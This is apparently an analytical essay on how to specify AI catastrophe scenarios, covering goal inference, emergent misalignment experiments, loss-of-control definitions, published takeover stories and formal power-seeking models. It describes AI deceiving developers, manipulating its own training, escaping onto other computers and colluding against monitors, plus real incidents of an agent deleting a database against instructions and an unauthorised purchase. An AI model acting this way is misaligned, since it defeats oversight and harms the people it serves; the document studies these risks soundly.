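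Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes a similar point in reply. He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental. A superintelligence could certainly think about ethics, but it needs a standard for deciding whether another goal is better than its own. If its current goal is to make paperclips, it will choose whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has.

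There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser calculates that changing its goal will produce more paperclips, so it makes the change. Bostrom adds less dramatic cases, such as an agent that changes its goal so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

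Häggström also denies that the Go machine's conclusions are arbitrary, because an intelligent machine avoids false beliefs as well as finding true ones. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then it is false that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, and a superintelligence would see this. The machine might choose differently if "negative utility" meant something objective, but Häggström thinks this would require three further claims to be true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but admits that, if they were, his argument would mostly fail, because it assumes that a machine can keep a goal like making paperclips.

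Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for us. If objective morality requires as much pleasure as possible, such a machine would have reason to convert our bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

The disagreement is about whether a machine must be open to moral reasons in order to defeat us. Human con artists suggest that it need not be. A good one knows what a promise means to the victim and can predict how the victim will rely on it, without feeling bound by it. Bostrom grants that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but he allows that a machine could lack the faculty for understanding them in that way and still excel at prediction and planning.

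Müller and Cannon could answer that such a machine lacks general intelligence. This would preserve their definition but would not make the machine less dangerous, and they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage. As with Bostrom's three senses of "intelligence", an author can avoid the dispute by listing the abilities the machine needs. The specification should also include a separate assumption that the machine's final goal stays the same throughout the scenario. Readers who think a machine can't combine these abilities with a fixed final goal then know which assumption to dispute.

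### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that watching a system can't reveal its goal without further assumptions. The paper divides an agent into a reward function $R$, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

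Suppose a machine can press a left or right button, and we see it press the left one. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Always chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Left |
| Presses left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Left |

The machine in the top row is a perfect maximiser of $R$. The one below it has the opposite reward function, $-R$, and is perfectly bad at getting what it wants. They always act alike, because

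$$\arg\max_a R(a) = \arg\min_a \big(-R(a)\big),$$

where $\arg\max$ and $\arg\min$ pick out the action with the highest and the lowest value. More observation won't help. If somebody adds a third button worth 5 to the maximiser, it is worth −5 to the minimiser, and both will press it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. This remains true even if the observer knows everything the agent would do in every situation.

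Occam's razor doesn't settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did, but apply it to the planner and the reward function together. Reversing both takes only a couple of extra instructions, so the maximiser and the minimiser are about equally simple. The planner in the bottom row, which ignores the rewards, gives close to the simplest possible explanation of any policy.

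A sensible account of a human being is probably much longer. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to distinguish the choices that reflect what people want from those that are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but haven't proved, that any such account is more complex than the silly ones. Their results also depend on the choice of programming language, as Legg and Hutter's score does.

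In physics, an ambiguity like this would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, by one of the same researchers, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, we can use either one. The same is true of the button-pressing machine as long as nobody alters it. But suppose engineers keep its reward function and replace its planner with a perfect maximiser. The improved machine presses left if the reward function was $R$ and right if it was $-R$. People often imagine a superintelligence as a present-day system that is much better at achieving its goals, but the present system's behaviour alone can't tell us what the improved one would do.

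We can judge one another's goals because we share assumptions about what people are likely to want and how they go wrong. When a beginner at chess loses a queen, we assume the beginner made a mistake, not that they wanted to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that they can't come from observation alone. We have less reason to trust these assumptions when the agent is a machine. That is a reason for caution about METR's conclusion, in August 2026, that the agents in a July incident seemed to be driven mainly by understanding how they were scored.

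### Services with no overall goal

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether a highly capable AI system needs an overall goal. He describes a future in which people use a large collection of AI services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. Someone planning a city might use one service to draft designs, another to estimate costs and a third to predict residents' objections, and then choose a plan. Other services would develop new AI, so the collection could keep improving without any single machine that improves itself. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could. Each might have a narrow objective, but the collection would have no $U$ to maximise.

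Drexler argues that we don't need to build a superintelligent agent to get the benefits of superintelligence, and that we could use advanced services to help manage the risks from agents. He doesn't say that superintelligent agents are impossible or safe.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that we have to read Drexler's claim carefully. Any system has a goal in a trivial sense, because we can invent a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for everything else. The interesting claim is that no simple goal explains what the collection does over a long period. That could well be true of a city planner's tools, which stop when they have answered a question. It is less likely to be true of a service that people ask to run a company for a year, since it would have to overcome unexpected obstacles without waiting for instructions. AI companies have also put a lot of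 effort into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so the market may not favor the kind of system Drexler describes.

An author can still use his alternative by writing "no overall goal" and checking whether the scenario ends in disaster anyway. If it does, the danger comes from the people who use the services or from how the services interact, as with Critch and Krueger's collections of programs that are unstoppable only as a group.

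### Malice after narrow training

Researchers have produced something like learned malice in experiments. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of code examples with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The model then sometimes recommended violence as a way to make money or called for the eradication of humanity in response to questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The researchers called the phenomenon emergent misalignment.

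The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences that don't invite a harmful ending. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, with different random seeds. One of the unfinished sentences was about what the speaker would do to somebody who had betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

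The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both seeds, and three more showed it with one. It tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs that produced it, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned.

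Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and anti-human sentiment. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before the extra training and $r'$ is the rate afterwards, they calculate

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

For example, a rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives 0.5, because the behaviour increased by half of the 80 points it could have. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests. Qwen's shift may be low because the training method left much of the model's unusual design untouched.

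Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. The results may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion. In the Domingues study, after training on insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions, averaged over all eight models, rounded to 0.00, but the training still increased discrimination by 0.18. A single score can therefore fail to show a change in behaviour, and two models with the same score can behave badly in different ways.

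The effect of the training looks more like a bad habit that spreads to similar questions than a new, villainous personality. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the villain reading in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they measured how closely the model's internal activity on each test question resembled its activity on the training examples. After training, the questions that had been most similar drew the worst answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between a question's distance from the training examples and the malice of the answer averaged −0.73. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as by turning bad medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average.

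Li and colleagues also instructed four ordinary models to act evil. The average correlation with distance was close to zero, compared with −0.75 for the models they had trained, but the four models varied a good deal. In Olmo-3.1, the correlation was −0.66 after the instruction and −0.65 after the training, so for that model the test doesn't distinguish an evil character from a learned habit.

Other findings suggest that the different kinds of harmful training have something in common. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the attention heads (small components that pass information between words) that contribute most to misaligned answers, and found that three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to representations of character that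 the model had before the harmful training. But the models may share some components without sharing a single harmful persona. Li and colleagues found that a correction derived from the insecure-code version of Olmo made the version trained on bad medical advice worse, raising its rate of misaligned answers from about 4 to 15 per cent.

An author who assumes a malicious character should therefore say when it appears and how long it lasts. Dubiński and colleagues found that some common countermeasures reduce emergent misalignment but don't prevent it from returning in particular contexts, so a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt triggers it. How long the character lasts matters even more for a long plan. Suppose a model acts like a villain 20 per cent of the time, and an attack takes ten steps. If the character appears independently at each step, the model will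 stay malicious throughout about one in ten million attempts. If the character lasts for the whole attack once it appears, the model will stay malicious throughout one in five attempts.

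## Stating the setting and what counts as failure

Suppose an AI system can find flaws in banking software and wants to move money into an account it controls. On a laptop with no network connection, it can't take anything. If a bank connects the same system to its internal network and asks it to test the software, it might succeed in an afternoon. The system has the same skills and goal in both cases, so an author who specifies only those hasn't said whether the bank loses money. The author also has to say how much the bank must lose before the scenario counts as a disaster.

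### Context, access and permission

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate three parts of the setting. They start from the problem that researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI escape human control, or how strong those abilities would have to be, which makes it hard for governments to write rules about them. But governments and companies can already decide where to use a system and what to connect it to.

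The deployment context is what a system does and where it does it. In an army, a system that transcribes old documents is much less dangerous than one that helps select targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could do severe damage and set off other failures before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure such as power grids, the armed forces, and AI research itself.

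Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world. A system that can write persuasive letters still can't email them without access to an email service. If it can open cloud accounts and manage their passwords, it can give itself more computing power. Permissions determine which actions the system is authorized to take. It might be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission to post but no connection to the site.

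An author describing a worst case has to say what enforces each permission. OpenAI trained its web-browsing agent Operator to ask for consent before buying anything, but it once made a purchase for someone who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Without a means of payment, Operator couldn't have made the purchase, whatever it had learned in training. Instructions limit a system that usually obeys, but an author who assumes the system has a hostile goal can't rely on them.

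Access can also change during the scenario. Stix and colleagues warn that an advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances and permissions. The setting should therefore state what access the system has at the start, and the capability assumption should determine how much more it could gain.

### Copies, time, other systems and people

Computing power limits how many copies of a system can run and how fast they work. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 hours of work, and inspectors come at the end of each week and have an even chance of noticing it. A single copy needs almost six weeks, so it has about a 3 per cent chance of getting past all five inspections in that time. Ten copies that divide the work evenly finish in just over four days, before the first inspection.

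The length of the scenario matters too. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger might be a goal that conflicts with ours or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the alignment problem wouldn't remove the danger. They argue that most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control. That is right if the annual risk stays constant, since a 1 per cent chance each year adds up to 63 per cent over a century. But if better safeguards halved the risk every year, the total would never reach 2 per cent. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the probabilities, so their conclusion depends on an unstated assumption about how fast safeguards improve.

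Other AI systems can help either side. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that AI models can monitor one another as long as they don't collude. If three monitors each miss one attack in ten, independently, only one attack in a thousand will get past all three. If the monitors secretly share the attacker's goal, adding more doesn't help. Barak thinks that when current models misbehave, they are usually misreading the task or pursuing it in the wrong way rather than covertly working towards an unrelated goal, but he accepts that this could change as they become more capable. He also suggests that defenders with much more computing power than their attackers would have the advantage in many situations, if intelligence increases with computing power and the defenders use theirs wisely.

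People may be unable to switch off a dangerous system even if nothing physically prevents them. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* compares removing widely used AI systems to ending the use of fossil fuels or turning off the internet. A company that stopped using AI would lose business to competitors that kept using it. Events might also move too fast for anyone to work out what was going wrong. If a scenario has the authorities shut the system down, its author needs to say who decides, how long it takes and what else stops working.

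In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes how several harms from AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, might combine into a catastrophe. He states his assumptions unusually clearly. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, and that change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools. He also assumes that no AI agent has an insatiable goal like the paperclip maximiser's, which is an assumption about goals more than about the setting. Readers who expect an AI to take over within days can see which assumptions they reject, and might still accept his conclusions about a slower world.

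### Is power what matters?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that risk depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people who worry about superintelligence are wrong to focus on intelligence instead. Humans owe much of their power to tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to those tools.

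Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence always brings much greater ability. According to a summary in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, they think many tasks contain a lot of irreducible error, which no amount of skill can remove. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and nobody can observe the toss closely, the best possible forecaster is right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than someone who always says heads. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect no superhuman leaps in geopolitical forecasting or persuasion. *The Power of Intelligence* similarly questions the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power, even with as much memory and computing power as anyone cared to give it.

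In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a long causal chain connects a gain in capability to its effects on society, and that the risks arise when people deploy AI. Kapoor made a related objection to the AI 2027 scenario in a Carnegie Endowment podcast, arguing that even a capable system can't wield real-world power without human and institutional choices.

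oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that it is deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. On this reading, Narayanan and Kapoor move from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and then conclude that it is normal. The first step is certainly open to doubt. Electricity also changed society gradually, but electricity doesn't make plans, and an AI agent can.

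This difference matters because an agent, unlike a tool, might use its abilities to get more power. A system that talks to people might persuade an employee to give it a password. It wouldn't need superhuman persuasion, because human con artists already do this. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a threat depends on access as well as intelligence, but their argument doesn't show that people will keep control over who gets access.

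### How sharp is the failure condition?

Extinction seems to be the clearest failure condition, since either someone is alive or nobody is, but it excludes disasters that almost everyone would call catastrophic. Michael Vermeer, a RAND Corporation scientist who led a study of AI and extinction, notes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

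An author can avoid this by specifying what share of the world's population must die. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* sets the threshold at 90 per cent, which would leave roughly 800 million survivors. The post's reasons are that such a disaster would make humanity more vulnerable to the next one, and that the world people rebuilt would more likely be much worse than much better. But the post includes any catastrophe that could plausibly kill that many people, so readers still have to judge what is plausible.

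Philosophers often use broader definitions. Bales adopts Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* examines an argument by Cappelen and colleagues, who say that AI destroys humanity if, within a few thousand years, it causes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny. These definitions include futures in which people survive without power, but nobody living in such a future could be sure the loss was permanent, because a rebellion might succeed a century later.

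Legislators need conditions that officials can apply much sooner. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as evading the control of its developer or user. Officials can count injuries and add up repair bills. But if a hundred separate incidents each killed 40 people and injured nobody else, 4,000 people would die without any incident reaching the casualty threshold. The gradual build-up of harms that Bales describes could fall outside the definition for the same reason.

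The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without quantifying it. Stix and colleagues apply this wording to a coding system that deleted a company's entire production database, although its user had told it not to change anything. Read literally, the definition covers this case, because the user couldn't reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues think the drafters didn't intend to include it, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

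Other definitions of loss of control are stricter or looser. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the deleted database. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warn of an "irreversible" loss of human control, which excludes even a loss that people could reverse only with great difficulty. By contrast, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which might cover a chatbot that wrote two pages when someone asked for one.

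| Failure condition | What someone would check | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Whether anyone is alive | How long small, isolated groups would last |
| 90 per cent of people die | The number of deaths | Over what period, and whether later famine counts |
| Permanent disempowerment | Whether people can still change their future | When the loss becomes permanent |
| Loss of control, as the EU Code words it | Whether people can direct, modify or shut down the model | How often they may fail before control is unreliable |
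| SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds | Deaths, serious injuries and damage in one incident | Where one incident ends, and how much the model contributed |

Stix and colleagues tried to place different outcomes on a common scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, of which 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the cost. They turned a cost of $d$ dollars into a score with the formula

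$$s = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} d}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}.$$

A loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Losses below $1.4 billion are excluded and called "deviations". This cutoff is based on the threshold that US officials used in 2011 for a cyberattack of national importance. It scores 62, although the top loss is about 390,000 times larger. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between the two limits, where people can contain the harm at great cost, and the other four ended in human extinction.

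The scale has two axes, one for how severe the harm is and one for how hard it is to stop, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so the graph can't distinguish a brief, terrible disaster from a milder one that lasts for decades. Dollars are also a poor measure of lost power. In one of Christiano's stories, people grow richer for a while as they lose real influence over society, and economists might record those years as a boom. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. An author who defines failure as disempowerment will need another measure.

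### Three published scenarios

A conflict between an AI's goals and ours doesn't show that any of these conditions would be met. Svarc compares AI systems with countries, which put their own citizens first and often come into conflict. Few people would conclude from this alone that countries will destroy humanity. We would first want to know what weapons they could use and why the people in charge would use them. Three works from 2025 try to give this kind of detail for AI.

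*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a series of models at an American company, each of which helps to build and align the next. Agent-4 is badly misaligned and deceives people so that its successor, Agent-5, will be even more misaligned. In one of the story's two endings, the AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, people slow down and stay in control.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable. As Barak summarises it, Sable comes to want to escape, manipulates its own training to keep that desire, and gets copies of itself out. It causes a pandemic, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources. It becomes more intelligent and pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology, making the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

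Vermeer's team at RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone, without asking whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 existing nuclear warheads. They judged the other two routes possible but immensely difficult.

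| Part | *AI 2027* | The Sable story | RAND's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The authors' best guess, with no separate worst case | No list of which features are pessimistic | Worst possible intention; realistic physics and human resilience |
| Capability | A series of models, each stronger than the last | Grows during the story, with no stated limit | Able to persuade people, hide its actions and survive without human support |
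| Goal | Conflicts with its developers' aims; exact content open | Acquired in training; exact content open | Human extinction; how the AI got this goal is blank |
| Setting | An AI company, a rival and the US government, with dates and numbers of copies | A company's computers, then other computers and physical resources | Existing weapons and industry; other AI systems and a time limit are blank |
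| Failure condition | Blank; the AI kills everyone in only one ending | An Earth where no human can live | Every human is dead |

Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story. It relies less on a sudden jump in capability and more on increasingly capable systems in plausible companies and government agencies. He also expects we would see warning signs if events were heading that way. His comparison is about capability and setting, and *AI 2027* gives readers more to check on both. But *AI 2027* doesn't define failure, which matters when people cite it as a prediction of catastrophe, because they may disagree about the ending in which people survive. Someone who objects to a small group controlling the most powerful AI could count that ending as a disaster too.

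RAND's failure condition is the clearest of the three, but one of its other assumptions is doubtful. Vermeer says an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed. The first requirement may not be necessary. In a story by Critch, companies run by AI pursue production until they have used up or destroyed resources such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people can no longer survive. None of these companies needs extinction as an objective. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of the three routes they studied but not of extinction in general.

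Critics have also questioned the missing time limit. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a fair objection to any conclusion based on a single attack, but Vermeer allows for later action against survivors, which is why his AI has to manage without human support. The reply also assumes people have already lost control, so it can't convince anyone who doubts that they would. Both could be right, because RAND asks whether an AI could exterminate people who can still resist, while the Observatory asks what it could do once they can't.

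### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a failure could happen. They put the failure at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. An AND gate means every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied this method in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). They focused on an AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself, and added diagrams of the decisions that could reduce the risk.

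A simplified tree of this kind might require three things: a self-improving AI becomes superintelligent, people fail to contain it, and its actions are unsafe. These go under an AND gate. Containment could fail because someone lets the AI out or because it finds a flaw in the hardware, so those two events go under an OR gate. If the events are independent, the probabilities are

$$P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n, \qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

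A plan with six necessary steps, each with a 0.8 chance, has a $0.8^6$ chance of succeeding, or about 0.26. Raising each step's chance to 0.9 doubles the total to 0.53. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 0.05 chance, the chance of disaster by at least one of them is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.40. Someone who studies one route can therefore correctly call it unlikely, even though disaster by some route is fairly likely.

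Cappelen and colleagues' argument has a similar structure. Humanity could survive because AI stops improving, people ban the research, powerful systems have no reason to destroy us, or we detect and disable those that do. Destruction requires all four protections to fail. If each independently had an even chance of failing, the probability of destruction would be one in sixteen.

Independence is a dangerous assumption when the adversary is a superintelligence. If a system capable of the first of the six steps could certainly do the other five, the plan's probability would be 0.8, not 0.26. For alternative routes, shared causes have the opposite effect. Suppose that all ten routes require an AI to escape, which has a probability of 0.5, and each then works with a probability of 0.1. Each route still has a 0.05 chance overall, but the total falls to

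$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 0.33.$$

If all ten routes depended on one shared event with a probability of 0.05, and each was certain to work once that event happened, the total probability would be only 0.05. An author should therefore estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and look for causes that several routes share.

A fault tree also includes only the routes somebody has thought of. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* warns that analysts who break one failure story into a chain of claims can miss other dangers. The post adds that if one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, the mistake has to be obvious to everyone who could make it, not just most of them. In a fault tree, this is an OR gate with an entry for each person. Bales's combination of harms is harder to draw, because a cyberattack on hospitals and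 a disease outbreak might each be manageable alone but disastrous together. The tree therefore needs an entry for the combination as well as for each event.

Adding detail makes a scenario easier to test, but it also makes the exact story less likely. If each step has a 0.9 chance of happening given the steps before it, a six-step story has a 0.53 chance and a twelve-step story has a 0.28 chance. The dates in *AI 2027* let readers compare the story with events, and a missed date would show that the story got the timing wrong, but not that the danger had gone. Similarly, proving that Sable's pandemic couldn't work would refute Sable's plan, but disaster could still come by another route unless every route needs a pandemic.

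## Checking whether the harm follows: formal models with worked numbers

Formal models leave out almost all the detail in a story like Sable's. With only two goods or four possible outcomes, we can calculate what a machine would do, then change one assumption at a time to see which causes the harm.

### A goal that leaves something out

According to Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It earned rewards for hitting checkpoints, so it kept circling to collect them and never finished the race.

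In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when an incomplete goal does serious damage. In their model, people's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so at some point a machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. People give the machine a proxy goal that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine raises its score on that goal as far as the world allows.

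Suppose two goods, $x$ and $y$, share 10 units of resources. People's true utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, but the machine's goal includes only $x$.

| State $(x, y)$ | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5), with 4 units unused | 1 | 3.24 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 4.47 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the machine helps people by putting the unused units into $x$. After that it can raise $x$ only by taking from $y$, and each unit it takes hurts people more than the one before. Moving the first four units makes people worse off by 0.47 in total, and moving the last one makes them worse off by another 0.84.

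People end up slightly worse off than they started. Their utility falls below its starting value of 3.24 only after $x$ passes 9.994, so a machine that stopped at $x = 9$ would have left them better off. The result also depends on the starting point. From (1, 1), where their utility is 2, even (10, 0) is an improvement.

Now suppose that people die without at least one unit of $y$. The results are the same as before up to (9, 1), where people's utility is still 4.00. The next step kills them, and the machine takes it because it raises the machine's score from 9 to 10, a gain of 11 per cent. This disaster requires two conditions, that people can't live without $y$ and that the machine can use it up. The first is true if $y$ is breathable air but not if it is a luxury such as opera. The second depends on the machine's capability and setting.

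Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers losses of any size. It requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the feasible states that give people at least $u$ form a compact set, which means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. If so, then for any $u$, however low, a machine that fully optimises the proxy will eventually push people's utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof goes roughly like this:

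1. Because the set is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy score. For $u = 3.5$ in the original two-goods example, that state is about (9.87, 0.13).
2. Take away a little of the omitted good and spend the freed resources on a good that the proxy counts. The proxy score rises.
3. The new state must give people less than $u$, because the old one had the best score of all the states that gave them $u$ or more.
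4. A machine that gets as close as possible to the maximum score must pass the old state's score, and every state with a higher score gives people less than $u$.

The machine can take away a little more of the omitted good only while the amount left is above the floor. If something guaranteed people 0.2 units of $y$, the machine would have to stop at (9.8, 0.2), where their utility is 3.58. In the original example the floor is zero, so complete optimisation never lowers their utility below 3.16, and the theorem's unlimited losses can't occur.

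The compactness condition excludes goods that can replace each other perfectly. If people's utility were $x + y$, the machine would still finish at (10, 0), but their utility would be 10, which is as good as under any other division of the resources. The theorem therefore applies only when the trade-offs get worse as the machine goes on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think this is realistic for a content recommendation system, whose designers might care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the community's well-being. In their simulation, true utility rose at first and later fell, whichever two of the four the proxy included.

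They also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the machine has to leave $y$ alone, it goes from (1, 5) to (5, 5), the best possible division. From (1, 2) it would go to (8, 2), where utility is 4.24, which is an improvement but not the best result. People can also keep changing the proxy so that it counts whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees an improvement if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. If it might destroy a lot of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$, people get their best guaranteed outcome by switching it off immediately. Changing the proxy or switching the machine off works only if the machine doesn't prevent it.

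### Why different goals favour the same means

Omohundro and Bostrom gave the classic reason to doubt that assumption. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a few means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents would pursue them. Some AI researchers think this worry comes from imagining machines as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore looked for a mathematical version of the argument that doesn't depend on human-like drives.

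Suppose a machine has to turn left or right and can't come back. On the left is a single end state, in which it is off for good. On the right it can choose among three end states and stay in whichever it likes best. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, and each end state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the chance that the machine turns right is

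$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75.$$

A symmetry explains this result. In this example, a goal assigns the rewards 9, 5, 3 and 1 to the four states. A goal that gives the 9 to the off state favours turning left. Swapping that 9 with the reward of a state on the right produces a goal that favours turning right. A given swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so at least as many goals favour right as favour left. Because the right has three states available for the swap, three times as many goals favour right. Of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards, 6 favour left and 18 favour right.

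Turner and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the long-run outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. For any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of rearranging them among the states make the larger side at least as good as the smaller. When rewards are drawn independently, every rearrangement is equally likely, so this share is also a probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raises the share from at least half to at least three quarters in a small example that also has one off state and three alternatives. In the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of outcomes, they suggest that perhaps only one goal in a million favours dying immediately.

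Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

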